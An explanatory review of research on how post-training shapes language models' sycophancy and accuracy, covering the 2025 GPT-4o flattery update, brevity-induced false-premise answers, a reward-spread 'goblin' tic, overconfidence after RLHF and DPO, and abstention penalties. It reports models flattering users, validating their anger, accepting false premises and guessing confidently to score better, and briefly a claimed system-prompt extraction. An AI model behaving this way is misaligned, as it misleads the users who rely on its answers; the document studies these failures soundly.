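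After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for a model with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to nearly 3 at the end, and all 20 values produced more sycophancy than their opposites. But the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to produce sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, some produced more sycophancy than their opposites and others produced less. A carelessly worded rule can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show how often developers write such rules.

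The largest effect required no training and came from putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone did not explain the rise. The users were invented, and real assistants often have less information about the people they talk to. Still, a product that stores information about its users may agree with them more than the same model does in tests without that information.

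### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in training rewards seems to have caused the best-known case of sycophancy in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

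The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total reward that comes from users' ratings, then

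honest score − flattering score = 0.4(1 − w) − 0.6w = 0.4 − w

The honest reply scores higher as long as users' ratings make up less than 40% of the reward. A developer could raise that share from 20% to 30% and the honest reply would still score higher, but a slightly larger increase after that would give the flattering reply the higher score.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the role of the thumbs-up reward is plausible but unproven. The company also gives no figures for factual errors. The case is therefore good evidence that a model's manner can shift suddenly, but weak evidence about accuracy.

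OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. The update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release, and it released the update. It has since said that it will treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch.

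OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that might explain the flattery. But the prompts would differ anyway because of OpenAI's Sunday change.

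The model's flattery was unintended and broke a public rule. Nobody at OpenAI had written a rule telling the model to flatter people, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune that its published specification for model behaviour has a section against sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

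OpenAI later claimed that GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic. The problem hasn't gone away, though, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the FIGS benchmark showed.

### Models that stop accepting corrections

Training against sycophancy can make a model stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate two reasons for changing an answer. A model may give up a right answer because the user objects, or it may correct a wrong one because it has seen evidence. They measure these with two rates:

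yielding = right answers abandoned under pressure ÷ right first answers

updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ wrong first answers

A good model has a low yielding rate under pressure and a high updating rate when given evidence. The user applies pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether the model is sure. The evidence is a short note, such as a Wikipedia passage, which the user presents either as a reference or as a personal opinion.

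Ma and colleagues used DPO to train four small open models to keep their correct answers under pressure. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

| Test | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
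| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

The model yielded less on all four tests, as intended, but on EX-FEVER it also lost most of its tendency to accept valid corrections. One likely reason is that the training examples rewarded the model only for keeping its first answer, so it could succeed by ignoring the user. The researchers also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both yielding and accepting valid corrections, which would make it hard to change one without the other.

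The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same training improved both the yielding and updating rates on PopQA. Training Llama on examples of both kinds reduced yielding on EX-FEVER by 26.4 points and slightly increased updating. Qwen3-8B, however, rarely yielded to begin with, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on every test.

The experiment never gives the model a false note, so a high updating rate might partly reflect a readiness to believe whatever the user tells it. Even so, if a developer reports only that a model gives in less often, the model may also be ignoring users who are right.

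### Short answers to false questions

A reward for brevity can also change the content of a model's answers. Suppose a user asks a question that rests on a false assumption. The reward model gives 1.0 to a full correction of 200 tokens, 0.7 to a confident false answer of 10 tokens, and 0.5 to a bare "That never happened", also 10 tokens. If the developer subtracts 0.002 per token to keep replies short, the scores become 0.60, 0.68 and 0.48, and the false answer scores highest. The bare correction is both short and true, but the reward model in tests by Sharma and colleagues nearly always ranked such corrections below a persuasive falsehood.

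The best-known experiment on brevity used instructions instead of rewards. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with questions based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the election. No country had such a plan, but a model could answer "Italy" and invent the details.

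The team used 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish. About half included an instruction to be brief, such as "answer the question in a few words". Three judge models voted on whether each reply presented the satire as fact. The instruction lowered scores by a statistically significant amount in 11 of the 17 models, with drops of up to 20 points.

Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have been the worst affected. PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*, which took its figures from Giskard's chart, reported that the model's resistance to hallucination fell from 84% with neutral instructions to 64% with short-answer instructions, so its failures more than doubled, from 16% to 36%. The model was also among those affected in the paper's own statistical tests, although The Decoder reported that it stayed largely stable.

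In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard explains the drop by saying that a good rebuttal needs space. That can't be the whole explanation, since "No country has such a plan" is only six words. The wording of the request may matter as much, because a question that begins "Which country" and asks for a few words invites the name of a country. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant effect, so a model can be brief without accepting a false premise.

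The result applies to a narrow kind of error. For questions that had a sensible answer, the judges accepted any reply, right or wrong, that didn't repeat the satirical answer. Length may matter much less on ordinary questions, as it did in the warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

The experiment also tested an instruction in a system prompt, so it provides no direct evidence about models trained to be brief. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before. Giskard's later *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) added models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found little or no improvement in hallucination over models 18 months older. Models that reason before answering were better at debunking a false claim when the user stated it outright, but no better when a question assumed it. The short-answer instructions led to errors on this second kind of question, so newer models could well be vulnerable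 to them too. But V2 doesn't report repeating the brevity comparison, and the models it covers are no longer the latest.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a playful style led the company's models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not very concerned until the creatures became much more common in GPT-5.4.

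ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Its system prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Nerdy replies therefore used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other replies.

The system prompt included an instruction to be playful, which could explain part of that difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared replies to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creature words higher. OpenAI had meant the reward to encourage a style, not creature metaphors in particular.

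OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If mentions tripled in Nerdy replies, for example, they roughly tripled elsewhere, from a much lower starting point. Refusals can spread to harmless prompts in a similar way, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then strengthened the habit:

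1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often in the replies it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of those replies as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the tic even more readily.

The fourth step matters most for the spread, because once an example is in the SFT data, its effect no longer depends on the original reward. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

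OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the cleanest test of its explanation. The evidence is still fairly strong, because the reward directly favoured the words and the habit grew in parallel in responses with and without the prompt. The company reports no loss of accuracy, and mentioning a goblin in a metaphor doesn't make an explanation false. The case matters for accuracy because a more harmful habit could spread the same way. A growing tendency to accept false assumptions, for example, would have been much harder to spot than goblins, which anyone can find by searching for the word.

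OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered those mentions out of its training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added a system prompt instruction to keep them out of Codex, its coding tool.

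## Why post-trained models state wrong answers with confidence

Post-training can change how sure a model is of an answer without changing the answer itself. People tend to act on answers that sound certain and double-check ones that sound hesitant, whether or not they are right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers who compare open models before and after post-training generally find that the base model is fairly well calibrated and the post-trained one is overconfident. They disagree about how much of the change comes from the training itself, and nobody has traced it to a particular kind of rule.

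### Measuring calibration

"Confidence" can mean the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, a figure it states ("I'm 80% sure"), or behaviour such as hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in another. Most studies use the probabilities, which exist for every answer, but ordinary users see only the text.

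The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × | share right in bin − average confidence in bin |

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with 60% confidence and 50 with 95% confidence. It gets 30 of the first 50 right (60%), so that bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. It gets 35 of the other 50 right (70%), so that bin has a gap of 25 points. The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

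A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example got 65 of the 100 questions right, so if it had attached 65% confidence to every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but readers couldn't have used those figures to decide which answers to doubt. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

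### GPT-4 and the effect of reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documented the problem in a leading commercial model. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, it found that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsens their calibration even when it improves accuracy. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from open models whose developers publish both the base and the post-trained weights.

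*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes the effect to a difference in what the training stages reward. Pretraining and SFT penalise a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If 60% of similar passages continue with A and 40% with B, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. This training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards real frequencies, at least on text like the training text.

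Reinforcement learning pushes language models towards whichever reply gets the higher average reward. For example, a model may be unable to tell apart a group of questions on which answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, A scores 0.2 more on average. Under the RLHF objective with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 60% to 92%. A is still right only 60% of the time, so the model's probabilities are now overconfident, even though the reward depended only on correctness. Raters who like assertive replies, or benchmarks that reward guessing, could only add to the effect.

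### Fine-tuning on facts the model has not learned

SFT can also cause false statements, even when every training example is true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer factual questions from memory, and varied the share of examples whose facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

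The common explanation is that such examples teach a model to answer without any basis. Suppose an example asks where a little-known chemist was born and gives the answer as Ghent. If the pretraining text covered the chemist, SFT mainly teaches the model to recall a stored fact. If it didn't, SFT makes the model more likely to answer "Ghent" with no stored fact to support it, and the model may learn to name a particular town in response to other questions it can't answer. The linear rise is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

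If the account is right, training a model on a contractor's excellent reply can make the model less accurate when the reply contains facts it doesn't know. The model learns these unfamiliar facts late in training, so stopping early should limit the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also see their results as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining and learn to use them more efficiently in fine-tuning.

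### Confident errors before and after post-training

In the preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim so far about post-training and confident errors. They tested five pairs of base and post-trained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

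| Model | Confident answers, base | Of these, wrong | Confident answers, post-trained | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 97 (4%) | 5,499 | 1,366 (25%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 50 (3%) | 6,908 | 1,768 (26%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 38 (3%) | 5,592 | 596 (11%) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 56 (3%) | 5,326 | 560 (11%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 104 (4%) | 8,788 | 2,061 (23%) |

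The post-trained models made between 10 and 35 times as many confident errors as their base models. For Mistral-7B the factor was 14, because the post-trained model gave 2.2 times as many confident answers and those answers were 6.3 times as likely to be wrong. About one in 25 of the base model's confident answers was wrong, compared with about one in four of the post-trained model's. Still, about nine in ten of the post-trained model's nearly 13,000 wrong answers fell below the confidence threshold.

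Some of the confident errors concern well-known facts. Mistral-7B's post-trained version named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with an average probability of 0.992, and Qwen3-8B gave Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan (the capital is Regina) with 0.987. Asking again would often not have exposed such errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled new replies with some randomness, Mistral-7B repeated its confident errors 68% of the time and Qwen3-8B 72%.

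The researchers also looked for the right answer among the candidate tokens for the start of the model's reply. In Mistral-7B's confident errors on TriviaQA, the right answer was among the top five candidates 46% of the time, compared with only 21% on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. Some of the errors therefore seem to involve facts the model had partly learned, while many others seem to be confident guesses about things it had never learned.

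### Why the DPO loss keeps falling

Huang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to see where the confidence comes from. The model's developer has published a copy from each stage of post-training.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% of questions | 0.28% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
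| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

The number of confident errors rose at every stage, including the last, which rewarded only correct answers. It went from 63 to 258, then 621, and finally 852.

Huang and colleagues put most of the blame on preference training, and their theory concerns DPO. With π and π_ref as in RLHF, let Δ be the amount by which training has moved the preferred reply y₁ and the rejected reply y₂ apart:

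Δ = ln[ π(y₁|x) ÷ π_ref(y₁|x) ] − ln[ π(y₂|x) ÷ π_ref(y₂|x) ]

loss = −ln σ( βΔ )

The loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model, except that the model's own probabilities take the place of the scores. With β = 0.1, it is 0.69 when Δ is 0, 0.31 when Δ is 10, 0.13 when Δ is 20 and 0.02 when Δ is 40. Its slope is

d(loss)/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

which is negative for every finite Δ. The pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

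The formula does not depend on whether the model has any grounds for preferring y₁. Suppose the prompt asks for the birthplace of an obscure painter, y₁ and y₂ name different towns, and the base model never learned the answer. Training can reduce the loss on this pair indefinitely by making the first town more and more probable relative to the second. SFT has a weaker effect, because it raises a token's probability less as that probability approaches 1, and because people word the same thing in different ways, which keeps most probabilities well below 1.

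Huang and colleagues claim to prove that DPO drives a model's confidence towards certainty on facts it lacks. The argument has a gap, because the loss depends only on Δ, the log of how much the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies has changed since training began. Suppose both replies start with a probability of 1%. If the preferred reply rises to 50% and the rejected one falls to 0.01%, Δ is ln 5,000, or about 8.5. If they instead fall to 0.5% and 0.0001%, Δ and the loss are the same, but the model has become less confident in the preferred reply. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DPO produces certainty in practice.

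### A ceiling on the gap

The proposed remedy stops rewarding the gap once it is wide enough:

bounded loss = −ln σ( min(βΔ, M) )

M = 3.8 × e^(−H ÷ ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's prediction for the first token of the reply, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. If the starting model is certain, H is 0 and the ceiling M is 3.8. If it spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, H is ln V and M is 1.4. Once βΔ reaches M, the loss is flat and the pair no longer affects the weights. One weakness is that H reflects uncertainty about only the first token, which may have more to do with phrasing than with facts.

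The team further trained the post-trained Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs, with standard DPO and with the bounded loss, for up to ten passes through the data. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors.

| Passes | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, bounded | Reduction | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
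| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% | 42.9% | 47.6% |

The 35.3% reduction in the paper's abstract comes from the eighth pass of what the researchers call a stress test. At that point the bounded model made 850 fewer confident errors than the standard one. Of those errors, standard DPO had added 794 since the start, and the starting model had already been making the other 56. The bounded loss therefore kept overconfidence from increasing, without lowering accuracy, but it barely reduced the overconfidence that Mistral's own post-training had produced.

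The first row also fits the theory poorly. A single pass of standard DPO added only 15 confident errors, whereas the step from base model to post-trained model had added more than a thousand. Lowering β to 0.05, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raised the count somewhat, to 1,701, as the theory predicts. At β = 0.2, the count fell slightly below its starting value. In Qwen3-8B, DPO produced no runaway growth in confidence, and the bounded loss made no real difference. DPO can clearly inflate confidence when a developer applies too much of it, and the Tülu 3 results suggest that a full-sized DPO stage matters too, but these experiments don't establish DPO as the main cause of confident errors in ordinary models.

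### How far the finding holds up

Chat formatting accounts for part of the increase. Post-trained models, unlike base models, normally receive a question inside a template that marks who is speaking. Huang and colleagues tested three post-trained models with and without the template.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
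| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts of confident errors don't support this. Without the template, 51% of the increase in confident errors remained in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in Llama-3-8B. The comparison also isn't quite like for like, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the prompt without the template had none.

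Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found a much smaller effect of formatting in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They ran the same three-way comparison on six pairs of models with up to 70 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Post-training alone raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points and the chat template added another 2.7, so the change in weights accounted for about five-sixths of the total increase. Formatting may matter more when a model writes out an answer than when it picks a letter. In both studies, post-trained models were overconfident even without the template.

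Scoring seems to be a smaller problem. Huang and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained any accepted name of the right person or thing, so a correct answer with an unusual spelling could be marked wrong. But two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed 493 as real mistakes, so faulty matching can't explain a tenfold increase.

The definition of a confident answer is also a problem, because it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities rather than the probability of the whole answer. A three-token name passes the threshold of 0.95 even if the whole name has a probability of only 0.86. Wrong answers from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, averaged 41 tokens, and a reply of that length can pass with an overall probability of 0.12. An SFT version of the same model, which answered in shorter full sentences, had 13 confident errors, compared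 with 186 for the base model. Its count was low largely because ordinary variation in wording lowered its averages. The Tülu 3 results are more trustworthy because those answers stayed at about three tokens.

The paper's figures also conflict. In the main comparison, the highest ratio is 35.4, for Qwen3-8B, and the lowest is 10.0, for Mistral-Nemo-12B. The test of chat templates has the same highest and lowest ratios, but they belong to Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B respectively. The paper also gives three different counts of confident errors for Mistral-7B's post-trained version: 1,366, 1,615 and 1,630. Differences in prompts could explain some of these conflicts, but they can't easily explain why accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after post-training in the main results and rises from 36% to 48% in a breakdown by test. The share of Mistral-7B's confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25%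 in the main results and from 1% to 15% in the breakdown. The increase is large in both, but no single ratio is very reliable.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) also supports the general finding. It compared seven pairs of Gemma and Qwen models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and ECE rose sharply in all seven. For Gemma-3-27B, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while accuracy fell only from 49.4% to 47.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

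The effect of size is less clear. Huang and colleagues found more confident errors in Qwen3-14B than in Qwen3-8B. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the larger post-trained model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one, with an ECE of 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.17 for the 8-billion one. Little can be inferred from either result about the largest commercial models, whose developers don't release the base versions.

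These comparisons all test post-training as a whole, so any part of it could have affected the models' confidence. The stages of Tülu 3 separate the training methods, but each stage mixed many kinds of example. Fine-tuning on unsuitable text can also do general damage, as in the dispute over warm models. To attribute overconfidence to safety training or a style rule, researchers would need to compare the calibration of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the relevant examples.

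### Restoring calibration

Developers can reduce the loss of calibration. Hu and colleagues mixed the weights of a post-trained model with those of its base model. Xie and colleagues added a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescaled the probabilities without changing the weights.

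| Remedy | Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights (Hu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 0.320 | 0.065 | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| SFT after reinforcement learning (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B, seven tasks | 0.163 | 0.034 | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Rescaling (Luo and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.108 | 0.029 | unchanged | unchanged |

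The rows come from different tests and shouldn't serve as a ranking.

Mixing weights needs no training. In its simplest form, each weight of the new model is

λ × post-trained weight + (1 − λ) × base weight

where λ is between 0 and 1. The Llama result used a slightly different formula and λ = 0.7. The mixture was more accurate than either parent, since the base model scored 31.5%. Hu and colleagues report the best mixtures from a range of values, which flatters the method somewhat, but they also found that λ = 0.5 worked well across tests. The drawback is that mixing undoes part of everything post-training did. Toxic output increased as the mixtures moved towards the base model, and Hu and colleagues warn that refusals of harmful requests could weaken too. Only someone with both sets of weights can use the method.

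Xie and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. On open-ended questions, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For mathematics and trivia, they trained the model on its own correct replies, because imitating other people's can make a model worse. Training on the original solutions to GSM8K's problems lowered its accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on its own solutions raised it to 94.6%. AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

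These results may not carry over to other subjects, because the training data came from the same seven tasks as the test. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. But in the experiment, training on the same data lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.135 with reinforcement learning and 0.117 with DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and the model's inflated confidence. AUROC stayed about the same after reinforcement learning and fell to 0.785 after DPO.

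Rescaling divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two options have scores 4 points apart, the model gives the higher one a probability of 98%, and a temperature of 2 reduces that to 88%. The order of the options stays the same, so the answers don't change. Developers usually choose the temperature using questions with known answers. Luo and colleagues instead chose a temperature that made the post-trained model's behaviour on unlabelled questions resemble the base model's. This brought the expected calibration error (ECE) close to the 0.015 that the usual method achieved with labels. It also cut ECE from 0.167 to 0.024 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 in Gemma-3-27B.

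Software can use better probabilities, for example by looking a fact up whenever the model's confidence is low. With the recalibrated Qwen3-4B, Xie and colleagues got 95% of the accuracy gain from lookups while using them for only 58% of questions. Rescaling does not change the model's most probable answer, so a person reading that answer sees the same words as before.

Prompting a model to admit ignorance can remove confident errors, but it can also remove right answers. Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. On a test with equal numbers of confident right and wrong answers, this removed 75% of the errors but also 35% of the right answers. In the main comparison, Qwen3-8B's confident replies included nearly three right answers for every wrong one. If the same percentages held at that ratio, the instruction would be worth using only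 if a wrong answer did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Other fixes of this kind, such as taking the most common of several replies, typically removed fewer than one in ten confident errors when they kept nearly all the right answers.

Asking a post-trained model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models state their confidence in each of a question's four options as a percentage. Average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models with the chat template. A model that said 86% for every option would also have an ECE of about 0.61, because only a quarter of the options are right.

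Post-trained models state wrong answers with confidence partly because they are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, sometimes as the model's previous reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. Moving the answer into the user's message also lowered expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, by an average of 18 points. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it takes a second request for every answer and doesn't change the tone of the original reply.

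## Training models to admit what they do not know

Post-training can also make a model's answers more accurate. Raters can favour replies without invented facts, and a developer can reward a model for answering "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. Both approaches have reduced false statements in published tests, but the model usually becomes worse at something else or declines questions it could have answered.

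### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The classic evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who found that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of cases against 41%). They used tasks with a supplied text and counted anything that wasn't in the text as invented. The figures therefore measure how closely the models stuck to a source, and are little evidence of what the models knew.

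The team used TruthfulQA to test knowledge of the world. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The model's scores fell on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag), and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", because the training that made the model more useful to customers weakened some of its other abilities.

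Some of the drop in benchmark scores was avoidable. The team first tried a larger β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better. With about eight pretraining examples for every reply the model wrote, the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on reading comprehension and translation.

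### Why base models invent birthdays

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would state falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them taken from the training text and half of them random falsehoods. Anyone can use a language model to sort the pile, by accepting each statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The paper proves that a model which sorts badly must also write falsehoods:

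share of output that is false ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

Here δ measures a kind of miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is less than 0.003. If the model missorts 10% of the pile and δ is zero, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it states will be wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from another's the way it can infer the spelling of a new word from similar words. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

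This limit applies only to a model that closely imitates its training text. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, although it would be useless for predicting text. Post-training can teach a model to give that answer when it does not know, so Kalai and colleagues do not regard hallucination as inevitable.

### A penalty for wrong answers

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucination persists because of the way developers grade their models. Suppose a model believes its answer is right with probability c. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, answering scores c points on average and declining scores none. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever c is above zero.

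With a penalty of p points for a wrong answer, answering earns c − (1 − c)p on average. That is more than zero only when

c > p ÷ (1 + p)

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader sets the right-hand side equal to t, which gives

p = t ÷ (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. The paper prints 2, which seems to be a mistake, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The table shows the average score for answering, and declining always scores zero.

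| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

India's engineering entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and many hallucination tests have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main tests they use to compare models, and to state the confidence threshold in each question. If the threshold is hidden, heavier penalties favour models that answer less often. If it is stated, a single model can adjust when it answers and do best at every threshold, and outsiders can check whether it adjusts.

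The team found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an honest admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

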